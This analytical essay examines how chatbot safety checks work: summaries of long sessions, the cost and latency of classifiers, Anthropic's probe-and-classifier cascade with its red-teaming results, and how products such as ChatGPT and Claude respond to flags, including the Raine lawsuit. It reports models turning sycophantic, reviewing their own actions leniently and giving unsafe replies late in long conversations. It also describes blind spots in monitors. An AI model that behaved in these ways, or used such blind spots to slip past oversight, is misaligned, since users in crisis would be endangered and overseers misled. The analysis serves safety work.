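OpenAI chose another approach for businesses that use its API and don't want it to retain their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The customer stores the content, or holds the encryption keys if OpenAI stores it. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer can investigate it using the original records. Consumers don't have this option because, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, zero data retention has never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans.

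Anthropic instead requires customers of its most capable models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Keeping the text exposes more of what people wrote, but it lets someone check a doubtful alert against the conversation. If the conversation is deleted and only a summary is kept, nobody can make that check, so it matters more that the summary is accurate.

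### The ex-partner and the novelist

The 58-turn session with the question about public records would fit easily in a large context window, but Chen cites reports of developers compacting at as little as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. If the software compacted this session on turn 40, a summary written to continue the work would probably omit the rage on turn 4. The rage isn't a goal or a result, the conversation has since moved on, and Wang and colleagues found that instructions near the start survive least well. Pinning wouldn't help, because the user never stated a rule.

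A safety summary could preserve the outburst if its writer recognized it as important before the user asked about property records. OpenAI reserves its summaries for rare, high-risk situations, and many people are furious with a former partner at some point. If anger without a threat doesn't meet that standard, the model will have no note of the outburst at turn 58. If it does, OpenAI would have to keep notes on a great many people who never meant any harm.

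A useful note for this user might record that they expressed rage at a former partner, made no threat and didn't return to the subject. With that note, the model could name the office that keeps the register and ask why the user needs it. A note that recorded only "anger at former partner" would omit the facts in the user's favor, and the model might refuse a question anyone could answer with a web search.

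An ordinary work summary works better for the novelist. The most important fact for the checker is that the user and the model are writing a thriller, and summaries rarely omit the task itself. With that fact and the latest exchange, the checker could probably identify the threatening line as dialogue. But the summary would be less likely to mention the complaint about a landlord on turn 12, so if the victim in the book has the landlord's full name, neither the checker nor the model would detect the match.

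A model that writes notes for safety would be more likely to keep the complaint about the landlord, and it would also include the killing, but it might leave out that the killing happens in a novel. The note would then say that the user resents a landlord and has described killing a man with the same name. This would make a novelist look like someone planning a murder, even though the note could score 5 out of 5 for relevance.

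## Delay and computing cost

An accurate check can still be too slow or too expensive to run on every message. The company pays for the computing power it uses, and it can delay the start of the reply or slow the reply down once it has started. A check that uses more computing power doesn't always cause more delay. For example, reviewing every conversation overnight takes a lot of computing power but doesn't delay any replies. Even a small, inexpensive check delays every reply if it has to finish before the first word appears.

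A language model first processes the whole input, then writes the output one token at a time. A checker that answers with a single word does almost all its work while processing the input, so the amount of computing it needs depends mainly on the input's length.

### The cost of reading the history

Suppose a session has 100 turns of 500 tokens each, and a checker runs once per turn:

| What the checker reads each time | Calculation | Tokens over the session |
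|---|---|---|
| Current turn | 100 × 500 | 50,000 |
| 300-token summary and current turn | 100 × 800 | 80,000 |
| Last ten turns | 500 × (1 + … + 9 + 91 × 10) | 477,500 |
| Whole session so far | 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) | 2,525,000 |

A checker that rereads the whole conversation on every turn processes about 50 times as many tokens as one that reads only the current turn. But the conversational model also rereads the history on every turn, so a full-history checker that costs a tenth as much per token adds about a tenth to the input cost, however long the conversation is.

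The figure for the summary leaves out the cost of writing it. At the Claude Fable 5 prices that Tirmazi and colleagues used, a token the model writes costs five times as much as one it reads. Rewriting the summary after every turn therefore costs as much as reading 100 × 300 × 5 = 150,000 more tokens. That brings the total to 230,000, even if the same request both checks the turn and updates the summary. Updating the summary every ten turns reduces the writing cost, but the checker must also read the turns since the last update. The total is then about 363,000, not far below the total for the ten-turn window.

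### How caching lowers the bill

Providers can store the results of the input phase and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text, which is called prompt caching. Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* lists the prices for Claude models: storing text costs 25% more than ordinary input, and reading it back costs 90% less. In the example, a full-history check stores 500 new tokens per turn and reads the rest from the cache:

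50,000 × 1.25 + 2,475,000 × 0.10 = 310,000

Checking fifty turns now costs as much as 310,000 ordinary input tokens, about six times as much as checking only the current turn.

A ten-turn window gains almost nothing from caching. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, the prompt has to match the cached version exactly from the start, and the model must reprocess everything after any change. From turn 11 on, the window begins with a different message each time, so none of the conversation in it matches. The window therefore costs nearly the full 477,500, more than reading the whole session with a cache.

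Dropping old turns in batches would avoid this, and Claude Code already drops old images this way. If the window grows to twenty turns and then loses the oldest ten at once, the figure falls to about 176,000. Once the conversation reaches ten turns, the checker always has at least the last ten.

Long pauses can eliminate the savings from caching. On Google Cloud, the cache lasts five minutes from its last use. If the user takes a longer break before turn 100, the checker has to store the whole session again, which costs 62,500 instead of about 5,600. If every turn followed such a break, the total with caching would be about 3.16 million, more than rereading everything without it. Someone who returns to the same distressing conversation over several days could easily produce this pattern. Other settings keep the cache for up to 24 hours, which would help.

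*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings from caching in research agents with a 10,000-token system prompt. The best caching strategy for each of four models cut costs by 41% to 80% and made the first token arrive 6% to 31% sooner. These speed gains are well below the 80% maximum given in *Silent and Costly* (2026). With GPT-4o, caching the whole context delayed the first token by about 9%, while caching only the system prompt made it arrive 31% sooner.

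Most of the cost savings came from the system prompt, which stayed the same throughout. A checker with a long, fixed safety policy should benefit similarly. The 310,000 figure for rereading the conversation is less certain because it comes from a price list rather than a measured session.

### Why a trimmed view can't use the main model's cache

The stored results are one model's internal calculations, and the calculations for each token depend on all the text before it. A different model therefore can't use the conversational model's cache, even for identical text, but the same model can if the text is identical from the beginning. For example, when Claude Code compacts a session, it sends the full history with a request for a summary at the end, so Claude can read the history from the cache. A safety question added at the end of the conversation can use the cache in the same way.

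A trimmed transcript matches the original only up to the first omission. If the software removes Claude's replies, as auto mode does with Claude's prose, everything after the first missing reply needs new computation. A different system prompt would end the match even earlier.

Trimming can therefore save less than it seems to. In the 58-turn session with 400-token turns, removing the assistant's earlier replies cut the text from 23,200 tokens to 3,250. But if the same model can read most of the full version from its cache, the full version costs about as much as 2,800 uncached tokens, slightly less than the trimmed one. If the checker keeps its own cache between turns, the trimmed version becomes cheaper again, at about 800 tokens.

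Asking the same model in the same context takes the least computing to review the full history, because the review can reuse the cache, but Khullar and colleagues found that models in this setting are lenient toward their own actions. A review in a fresh context usually can't reuse the cache, so a company that wants an independent review of the full history has to pay to process that history again.

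Flagging a request can also add to the user's bill. When a safety classifier flags certain requests in Claude Code, the software reruns them on a fallback model and continues the session there. The fallback model has no cache for the conversation, so on turn 100 of the example it has to process about 50,000 tokens from scratch. After a false alarm, the user still gets an answer but waits longer and pays more for it.

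### Before, during or after the reply

A check on the user's message can run while the conversational model is still processing it. In *RealGuard* (2026), guard models with 1 to 8 billion parameters took 29 to 68 milliseconds to classify an input. In *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter chat model took 104 milliseconds to produce its first token from a 1,000-token prompt. At those speeds, the guard would often finish first and add no delay. In *RealGuard*, producing an explanation that people can audit took another 218 to 245 milliseconds, so a product might request one only for flagged messages.

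Checking the reply is harder because chat products usually display text as the model writes it. A product can hold back the whole reply until the check is complete, which prevents all the harm the checker detects. But at 40 tokens a second, the user would wait four seconds to see any of a 160-token reply. If the product displays the text immediately and checks it at the end, the user may already have read harmful text by the time the product removes it.

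Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, propose a compromise. The software releases the reply in pieces of about ten tokens and checks each piece while the model writes the next one. Yu and colleagues estimated how much this would add to the total time for an average reply of 160 tokens, using a checker that takes 36 milliseconds:

| Arrangement | Added time at 20–160 tokens per second | Added time at 320 tokens per second |
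|---|---|---|
| One check after the whole reply | 36 ms | 36 ms |
| Stop writing during each check | 576 ms | 576 ms |
| Check each piece while writing the next | 36 ms | 102.5 ms |

At 160 tokens a second, the model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write a ten-token piece. A 36-millisecond check of one piece finishes while the model writes the next, so only the last check adds a delay. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes each piece in about 31 milliseconds, so the checker falls about 5 milliseconds further behind with each one. These estimates come from simulated timings, and the delays would be less regular if the pieces varied in length.

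A fast checker isn't much use if it stops too many harmless replies. On average across five safety test sets, SentGuard detected 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences, but it also flagged 7.4% of the safe ones. Ordinary conversations would probably cause fewer false alarms, but a product would need a rate far below 7.4%.

If a product releases each token without waiting for the check, a slow checker lets more of the reply through. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, estimate how many extra tokens reach the user:

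extra tokens = max(0, ⌈r / g⌉ − 1)

Here r is the time the checker takes to decide, g is the time the model takes to write a token, and the brackets mean rounding up. Their guards took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, and the faster of their two chat models took 9.8 milliseconds per token. On average, no extra token would get through, although the slowest guard had only 0.3 milliseconds to spare.

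General-purpose models are much slower judges. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) measured delays of 1.5 to 5.9 seconds per prompt. During a four-second check, a model that writes a token every 9.8 milliseconds would write 408 extra tokens, more than twice the length of SentGuard's average reply. Such a judge finishes too late to stop a typical reply partway through, but it can still decide whether the conversation should continue.

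Even a fast checker can't flag a reply until the reply contains something it can recognize as unsafe. The largest checker that Kavumba and colleagues trained caught 92.6% of 813 unsafe replies by the end of the sentence marked as unsafe, caught 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a model wrote a series of disguised taunts about someone's weight. The user had already received four taunts when their checker stopped the reply at token 105 and blocked six more.

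Wei and colleagues' checker uses the conversational model's internal states, so it doesn't have to reread the prompt. It delayed the first token by 24 milliseconds and added about 2.3 milliseconds to each token after that. A 1,024-token reply took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3, which is still faster than most people read. The added time barely changed as the prompt grew from 128 to 2,048 tokens, while the conversational model's own time to the first token rose from 25 to 203 milliseconds.

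A separate checker of the same size would also have to process the prompt. If its reading time grew at the same rate, a 50,000-token history would take more than four seconds without a cache. This estimate goes far beyond the lengths Wei and colleagues tested, but it illustrates how the extra computation for a long history could cause a delay.

How late a check can come depends on the harm. In the medication case, the dangerous part may be the first word, "yes", so the product would have to check at least the opening of the reply before showing it. A review a minute later could still help if the product sends a correction before the user skips a dose. In the ex-partner case, a later review can't take back information the user has already read, though it can lead to more caution on the next turn.

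An agent's irreversible actions need a check beforehand. A judge that takes four seconds per command would add about 13 minutes to a run of 200 commands. That might be acceptable in a run that lasts all day, but not in one that a programmer is watching. Auto mode has a quick first stage that keeps most commands from waiting for a longer review.

### How Anthropic reduced the cost

Anthropic's classifiers for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of a company making a check cheaper. The first generation increased computing costs by 23.7%, Anthropic reported, and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the later systems with Anthropic's newer version of that design:

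| System | Computing cost | Traffic sent to the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | – |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | – |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | about 10% |
| Cascade of a probe and an exchange classifier | 3.5 | about 5.5% |

The exchange classifier's larger model increased computation by half, and the cascade system that followed reduced it by a factor of 5.4. Anthropic's newer classifier and more efficient software would have cut computation to a third even without a first stage, and checking in two stages reduced it by roughly another factor of 1.8.

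The first-stage model cost about a third as much as the second-stage model, but it processed all the traffic, while the second stage received only a tenth. The first stage therefore accounted for (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/10) ≈ 77% of the total cost. Sending fewer conversations to the second stage would have saved little, so Anthropic needed a cheaper first stage.

A probe needs almost no extra computing because the conversational model has already computed the activations. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* using Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the separate 4-billion-parameter version as a checker needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. With a probe as the first stage, the whole system used about a fortieth as much computing as the single exchange classifier. If 100 in the table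 still corresponds to 23.7% of the model's own computing, the final system adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The probe scores each token as Claude writes and keeps a running average. When the average crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

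Both scores are logits, which are positive when a component rates harm as more likely than not. Suppose the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −1. The final score is 1.10 − 0.45 = +0.65, so the system would refuse if the threshold were zero. A more confident classifier score of −3 would outweigh the probe's score, making the final score −0.25, and the reply would go through.

Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps because the probe and the classifier make somewhat different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, their scores agreed less than those of two ordinary classifiers did. The combination also let through fewer attacks than either component alone. That result is probably a little optimistic, since the researchers chose the weights for this comparison on the same exchanges. They also cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't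 cover very long sessions.

Anthropic ran the final system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where a system scores live queries without acting on the scores. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system. They found one serious failure, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that gets detailed answers to all eight test questions.

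The red-teaming suggests that Anthropic didn't give up much protection to save computing, although one failure is too few to rank the final system above the earlier ones. A bounty program can also miss what more determined experts would find. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the version of the cascade that had no probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

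The check needs little computing partly because of its subject. Few conversations come near weapons of mass destruction, so the probe can clear nearly all of them without the second stage. Anger, illness and despair are much more common. If a check for those subjects sent 30% of traffic to the second stage instead of 5.5%, the second stage would need more than five times as much computing.

### Whether cost still favors reading less

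Reading only the current turn is still the cheapest option for a separate text classifier, but the price difference is often small. At $1 per million input tokens, a tenth of Claude Fable 5's price, a checker would cost 5 cents over the 100-turn session if it read each turn alone. Rereading the full history would cost 31 cents with a cache and $2.53 without one. The extra 26 cents for cached rereading would matter to a company with a billion conversations, though few conversations last 100 turns.

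A cascade narrows the gap further. If the first stage sends 5.5% of turns, spread evenly over the session, to a checker that reads the full history, the checker processes an average of about 139,000 tokens per session, even without a cache. That is less than three times what a current-turn check reads and about one-eighteenth of what a checker would read if it reread the history on every turn. If the first stage is a probe, it adds almost no computation.

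For a company that runs its own model, cost is no longer a good reason to withhold the history from every check, but it is still a reason to read the history selectively. The argument for reading less is stronger for customers who use a model through an API, because they usually can't attach a probe and have to pay for each rereading. It is also stronger for long agent runs, where a single uncached reading can cost several dollars. In these cases a running record or a trimmed transcript makes sense, even though it loses some evidence.

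A cascade also needs a first stage that can identify which turns require the history. In the ex-partner case, a first stage that reads only the latest question can't do this. A probe might respond to the earlier rage, since the conversational model has it in context, but Anthropic's tests on weapons questions don't show whether a probe can connect an outburst on turn 4 with an ordinary question on turn 58.

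## What chat products do when a check fires

Even an accurate and affordable check protects nobody if the product doesn't act on the result. Overreacting is also a problem, because some of the people a check flags are in no danger and mean no harm.

### What a false alarm costs the user

A product can respond to a flag in at least seven ways, and some are much harder than others on a user whom the check flagged by mistake:

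| Response | What a wrongly flagged user may lose |
|---|---|
| Block the reply | The answer, often with no explanation |
| Rewrite the reply | Part of the answer, perhaps without knowing it |
| Switch to another model | The tone or abilities of the model they chose |
| Add a note to the model's context | Nothing visible, but later replies may be more guarded |
| Show help resources | A moment's attention |
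| Pause the session | Time, and perhaps their train of thought |
| Alert a person | Privacy, and possibly an account or a relative's trust |

False alarms can easily outnumber correct flags when a problem is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million messages, it flags 450 of the 500 real cases and about 1,000 others, so about 31% of its flags are correct.

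Whether that is good enough depends on the response. Let p be the probability that a flag is correct, B the benefit of acting on a correct flag, and C the cost of acting on a wrong one. Acting does more good than harm on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

Suppose B is 20 for every response. If an unneeded helpline banner does 1 unit of harm, the product should show the banner whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. If a wrongly blocked reply does 10 units of harm, p has to be above 10/30, or about 33%, to justify blocking. If a mistaken alert to a relative does 60 units, p has to be above 60/80, or 75%. If a classifier's flags are correct 31% of the time, the product should show the banner but not block the reply or alert a relative.

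The benefits differ too, of course. A banner costs little, but it also does little for someone who ignores it.

### ChatGPT's layers in 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI described its safeguards for ChatGPT users in distress. It trains the model to refuse to give self-harm instructions, respond with empathy and direct the user to a helpline. Classifiers block replies that go against this training, with stricter protection for minors and people who aren't logged in. If OpenAI detects someone planning to hurt others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account or, when the threat is imminent, refer the case to the police.

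OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because it considered these conversations uniquely private. Its statement described human review only for threats to others, so an adult at risk of suicide depended mainly on the model's reply and the classifiers.

After a check blocks a reply, the same model writes the next one from the same history. Suppose that late in a session the model gives an unsafe answer half the time, and the classifier misses one in ten of those. The chance that an unsafe answer reaches the user is 5% per turn. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through over ten more turns is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. If the model's judgment has worsened, the product needs a response that lasts longer than one turn or has a different model or a person write the reply.

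### Handing the conversation to another model

OpenAI's router changes which model writes the reply. In September 2025, OpenAI announced a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. According to OpenAI's tests, its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently than its other models.

The router soon covered much more than emergencies. As The Decoder noted, Nick Turley later described it as stepping in for "sensitive or emotional topics". By October, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), the router was instead sending sensitive conversations on non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant, which could respond more quickly.

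A person in distress may not wait for a reasoning model to finish. OpenAI also had a general router that chose between faster and slower models for ordinary questions, and later rolled it back. According to a source cited by The Decoder, that router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question.

The safety router is gentler than a block because a wrongly flagged user still gets an answer. But some users resented it, including a subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* who complained of "silent overrides". According to Turley's statement, reproduced by Willison, ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but a user who didn't suspect a switch had no reason to ask. Telling users about the switch would be more honest, but it might make an upset person feel that ChatGPT was treating them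 as a problem.

The new model has to continue a conversation that may have already gone wrong. In a similar test, Anthropic had newer Claude models continue real conversations from the middle. The conversations involved mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, and older Claude models had sometimes handled them badly. The newer models treated the earlier replies as their own. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%.

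Switching to another model can therefore help a lot or very little, depending on the model and the subject. When Anthropic repeated the test with conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, or told users what they wanted to hear, the models' ranking reversed. Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so the low figures may partly reflect conversations that needed little correction. Even so, the model that recovers best from a badly handled crisis may be a poor choice for a user seeking agreement with a false belief.

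The router chooses a model for each message, so the more careful model may write one reply and the original model may write all the later ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) lists the main safeguards for sensitive conversations without mentioning routing, so it isn't clear how much ChatGPT still relies on routing.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected their son's crisis and that OpenAI failed to act. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, automated moderation scored every message and image in real time from September 2024 until Adam's death in April 2025. It allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The complaint also alleges that the systems never stopped any of the conversations, although OpenAI could have stopped them, redirected Adam to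 safety resources or referred messages for human review.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer in court, it argues that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown significant risk factors for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also argues that he broke its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safeguards (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). The family's lawyer rejects this account and accuses OpenAI of releasing the model, GPT-4o, despite concerns about flattery and safety.

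The two sides' numbers are compatible. A system could flag 377 messages and the model could recommend help 100 times without anyone stopping a conversation or alerting a person. The sides disagree partly about whether repeatedly recommending help was an adequate response to so many warnings.

The complaint alleges that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. If those figures are right, a stateful check that called for human review after ten flags in a week would have fired during that rise, even if no single message had scored above 90%. But the same check could also flag a novelist or a suicide prevention volunteer, so a reviewer would need to see the surrounding conversation.

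The complaint also describes a detection failure, alleging that the last image Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk despite months of earlier warnings. A check that scores an image in isolation can't take those warnings into account. Better responses to the flagged messages might have led someone to intervene earlier, but this image's score would not have triggered a response.

The complaint alleges that ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted material and stops the conversation, and it cites this as evidence that OpenAI could have intervened. The examples it quotes show only refusals of individual requests, and in one of them ChatGPT invites the user to ask for something else. They are reasonable evidence that OpenAI could block particular replies, but weaker evidence that it already had a tool for ending whole conversations.

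The family wants ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when someone discusses methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). This would prevent a model that has begun to give in from making things worse. It would also cut off someone who might still accept help, and it would do little if the person could open a new chat with no record of the first. The product could instead end all discussion of methods, keep talking to the person, and alert someone who can reach them. That would avoid some of these problems, but the model would have to stay safe for the rest of the conversation.

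The amended complaint also alleges that OpenAI relaxed safeguards on self-harm conversations in the months before Adam died, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *Time*. If so, some of the harmful replies reflect OpenAI's rules for the model and not just the model's behavior getting worse over a long conversation. A separate check that enforced the same relaxed rules might have allowed those replies too.

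In December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Eight state attorneys general had also sued the company in October, in separate but coordinated cases that Bernard and Hendrix (2026) covered in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

### Alerting someone outside the conversation

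Since the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI has added ways for ChatGPT to reach people who know the user. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert if automated systems and trained reviewers find signs of serious self-harm risk. The parents don't get access to the conversations.

Adults can use Trusted Contact, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026. The process has these steps:

1. The user names another adult, who has a week to accept.
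2. If automated monitoring detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves.
3. Trained reviewers assess the situation, which OpenAI tries to do in under an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up, with a suggestion to check in. The message includes no chat details.

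Human review should prevent many mistaken alerts, and the short message limits how much a mistaken one reveals. But the user learns about the possible alert before the reviewers have seen the case. Someone who was writing a song about despair may just find this odd, but someone with real suicidal thoughts might stop talking about them or remove the contact.

Human reviewers can handle only a small share of cases. NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week. If each of them triggered one review, the team would receive about 6,000 cases an hour (1,000,000 / 168 hours). An automated check therefore has to select the cases for review, and reviewers never see the ones it misses.

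People also have to know that the feature exists. A producer for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) opened a new account and wasn't told about Trusted Contact. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app, and it confirmed that the feature existed only after a reporter insisted. The reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never received a notice about it either. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the feature didn't yet work in voice mode and described adoption as good, but gave no numbers.

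Low enrollment would limit even a perfect detector. In an invented example where 10% of at-risk users have a contact, the monitoring detects 80% of their crises and reviewers confirm 90% of those, the alert reaches someone in 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 7.2% of cases. Raising enrollment could therefore matter more than improving the classifier.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before an emergency. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so they may be reluctant to name anyone. She still sees the feature as another chance for human support.

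### When a person reviews the flag and the response falls short

Human review can also lead to too weak a response. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a person whom Canadian police later identified as the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Police allege the shooter killed eight people and injured about 25 in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

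O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had reviewed the suspect's account and banned it. They didn't contact the police because they saw no credible and imminent planning. After the shooting, OpenAI found that the suspect had used a second account, which its system for finding repeat violators had missed.

In this case the check fired, people examined the account and OpenAI banned it. But a ban mainly protects the service. It doesn't reduce the danger to other people unless ChatGPT was essential to the plan, and it can stop OpenAI from seeing what the person does next. OpenAI missed the person's second account because a check on that account couldn't use what reviewers had learned from the first.

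OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible, so a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police under the new criteria. Looser criteria also mean more referrals of people who would never have hurt anyone. Users can appeal a ban, but an appeal can't undo a police visit. OpenAI hasn't said how many of these mistaken referrals there are.

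### Claude's crisis banner

Anthropic chose a much milder response for conversations about suicide and self-harm. A separate classifier scans active conversations on Claude.ai and shows a banner with helplines when it detects a possible risk. The classifier also flags fiction centered on these subjects. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, users can dismiss the banner, and whether they use the resources doesn't affect their account. Anthropic writes that it would rather offer unneeded help than miss someone who could use it.

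This makes sense under the cost formula, because a banner is worth showing even if it has only a small chance of being useful. A novelist writing about a suicidal character can dismiss it and continue working. But the banner doesn't change Claude's reply. If Claude has begun to agree with a user that their situation is hopeless, the banner offers another source of help, but the user still sees Claude agreeing.

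After a user sees the banner, it doesn't appear again for about two hours. Without that limit, the banner would keep appearing throughout a long conversation about grief. But a user who dismisses it during a low moment won't see it again if the crisis becomes much more serious an hour later. Until the two hours are up, the user depends mainly on Claude's own judgment.

Anthropic has tested its models' judgment. On single messages with a clear risk, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time. In longer conversations, it did so in 86% of scenarios, compared with 78% for Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for Opus 4.1. The longer test also has more requirements, such as asking clarifying questions and offering resources without overdoing it, so the drop in Opus 4.5's score doesn't measure the effect of length. Anthropic ran these tests without Claude's system prompt, which includes guidance on sensitive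 conversations, so the product may do better.

Claude can also end a conversation, but Anthropic built this ability as part of its work on the possible welfare of AI models. ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being* reports that Anthropic considers it an extreme measure for rare cases. The ability therefore differs from the automatic cutoff that the Raine family wants ChatGPT to have.

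A Meta spokesperson told Education Week (2025) that the company trains its AIs to avoid age-inappropriate discussions of self-harm, suicide and eating disorders with teenagers, and to connect them with expert resources. Because both protections are trained into the model, they could weaken if its judgment declines late in a conversation.

### Tests from outside the companies

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental health support for teenagers. It rated the overall risk "unacceptable" in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). The chatbots had become better at handling explicit statements about suicide, but the nonprofit found that their safeguards "degraded dramatically" in extended conversations.

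The assessment covers what the products showed testers, so it reflects safety features as well as the model's training. This makes it better evidence about the last premise than a test of the model alone. But it doesn't show which layer failed, since a missing helpline could mean that no check fired or that one fired and the product did nothing. Meta objected that the testing came before important safety updates.

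A later assessment of Claude was more favorable. Common Sense Media (2026) found that when testers signaled a crisis, Claude offered resources, including a way to call or text the 988 crisis line from the platform, and held firm when testers pushed back or changed the subject. But Common Sense Media concluded that Claude couldn't reliably choose whether to give information, listen or refer someone to help, and it advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support.

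Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. A product's pass rate therefore depends considerably on who grades the replies.

Researchers could test the interventions by simulating the same crisis on turn 3 and turn 58. They would record whether the reply was safe, whether help resources appeared and how long those resources took to appear. They could measure false alarms by repeating both tests with fictional or academic conversations. Only the company could check whether an alert reached a reviewer.

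### The test cases with a blocker and a router

The three invented cases turn out very differently under two simple designs. One, the blocker, reads only the latest exchange and replaces an unsafe reply with a generic refusal. The other, the router, reads the conversation and sends sensitive messages to a more careful model, one message at a time.

The blocker does nothing about the angry ex-partner on turn 4 if the model's reply is calm, and it passes the ordinary answer about public records on turn 58. The router would probably switch models on turn 4, when the user is furious, but that switch has ended long before turn 58. The router then has to connect the property question with the earlier anger. If it does, the careful model can answer with that anger in mind. If it checks only the latest message for emotional language, the original model answers as usual.

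The blocker may reject the novelist's threatening line and keep rejecting slightly different versions of it. The router lets the book continue, but a different model may write the line more timidly. If the thriller keeps setting off the router, the novelist could get a chapter in two voices without knowing why.

In the medication case, the blocker can catch a reply that tells the user to stop, but its refusal doesn't help him. The router may not switch, because a calm question about side effects doesn't resemble acute distress. If it does switch, the careful model receives fifty turns of pleading along with the original model's concessions. Anthropic's tests suggest that some models would recover and others usually wouldn't.

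A product could combine the two designs here. The blocker would hold back the "yes", and a second model would write a more helpful replacement from the user's messages alone, leaving out the first model's earlier concessions. Writing the replacement would take a few extra seconds, which is acceptable in a conversation about medication.

### How the published designs compare

The chat systems mostly change a later reply, offer help or contact someone, while the agent systems can stop an action before it happens. The table is based on each company's published description of its system, and "unstated" marks details missing from those descriptions.

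| System | Who judges | What it sees | What it remembers | When it acts | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's trained behavior | The conversational model | The conversation | Only what is in its context | While writing the reply | Refuse, calm the user, suggest help |
| ChatGPT's blocking classifiers | Separate classifiers | The reply; other context unstated | Unstated | In real time | Block the reply |
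| ChatGPT's safety router (2025) | An automated router | The conversation's context | Unstated; each switch is temporary | Before a reply | Hand the reply to another model |
| ChatGPT's safety summaries | A safety-trained model writes notes; ChatGPT decides | Earlier conversations | Short notes, for a limited time | When a serious concern makes them relevant | Make later replies more careful |
| ChatGPT's review of violence | Automated tools, then trained staff | The flagged content, its surroundings and past behavior | Patterns over time | After a flag | Ban the account, notify police |
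| Trusted Contact | Automated monitoring, then trained staff | Signs of self-harm risk; extent unstated | The chosen contact | After review, ideally within an hour | Notify the contact |
| Claude's crisis banner | A separate classifier | The active conversation | That it recently showed a banner | During the conversation | Show helplines and a safety plan |
| Anthropic's weapons cascade | A probe, then an exchange classifier | Claude's activations, then the exchange | A running average of the probe's scores | While Claude writes | Refuse the exchange; the trial only recorded scores |
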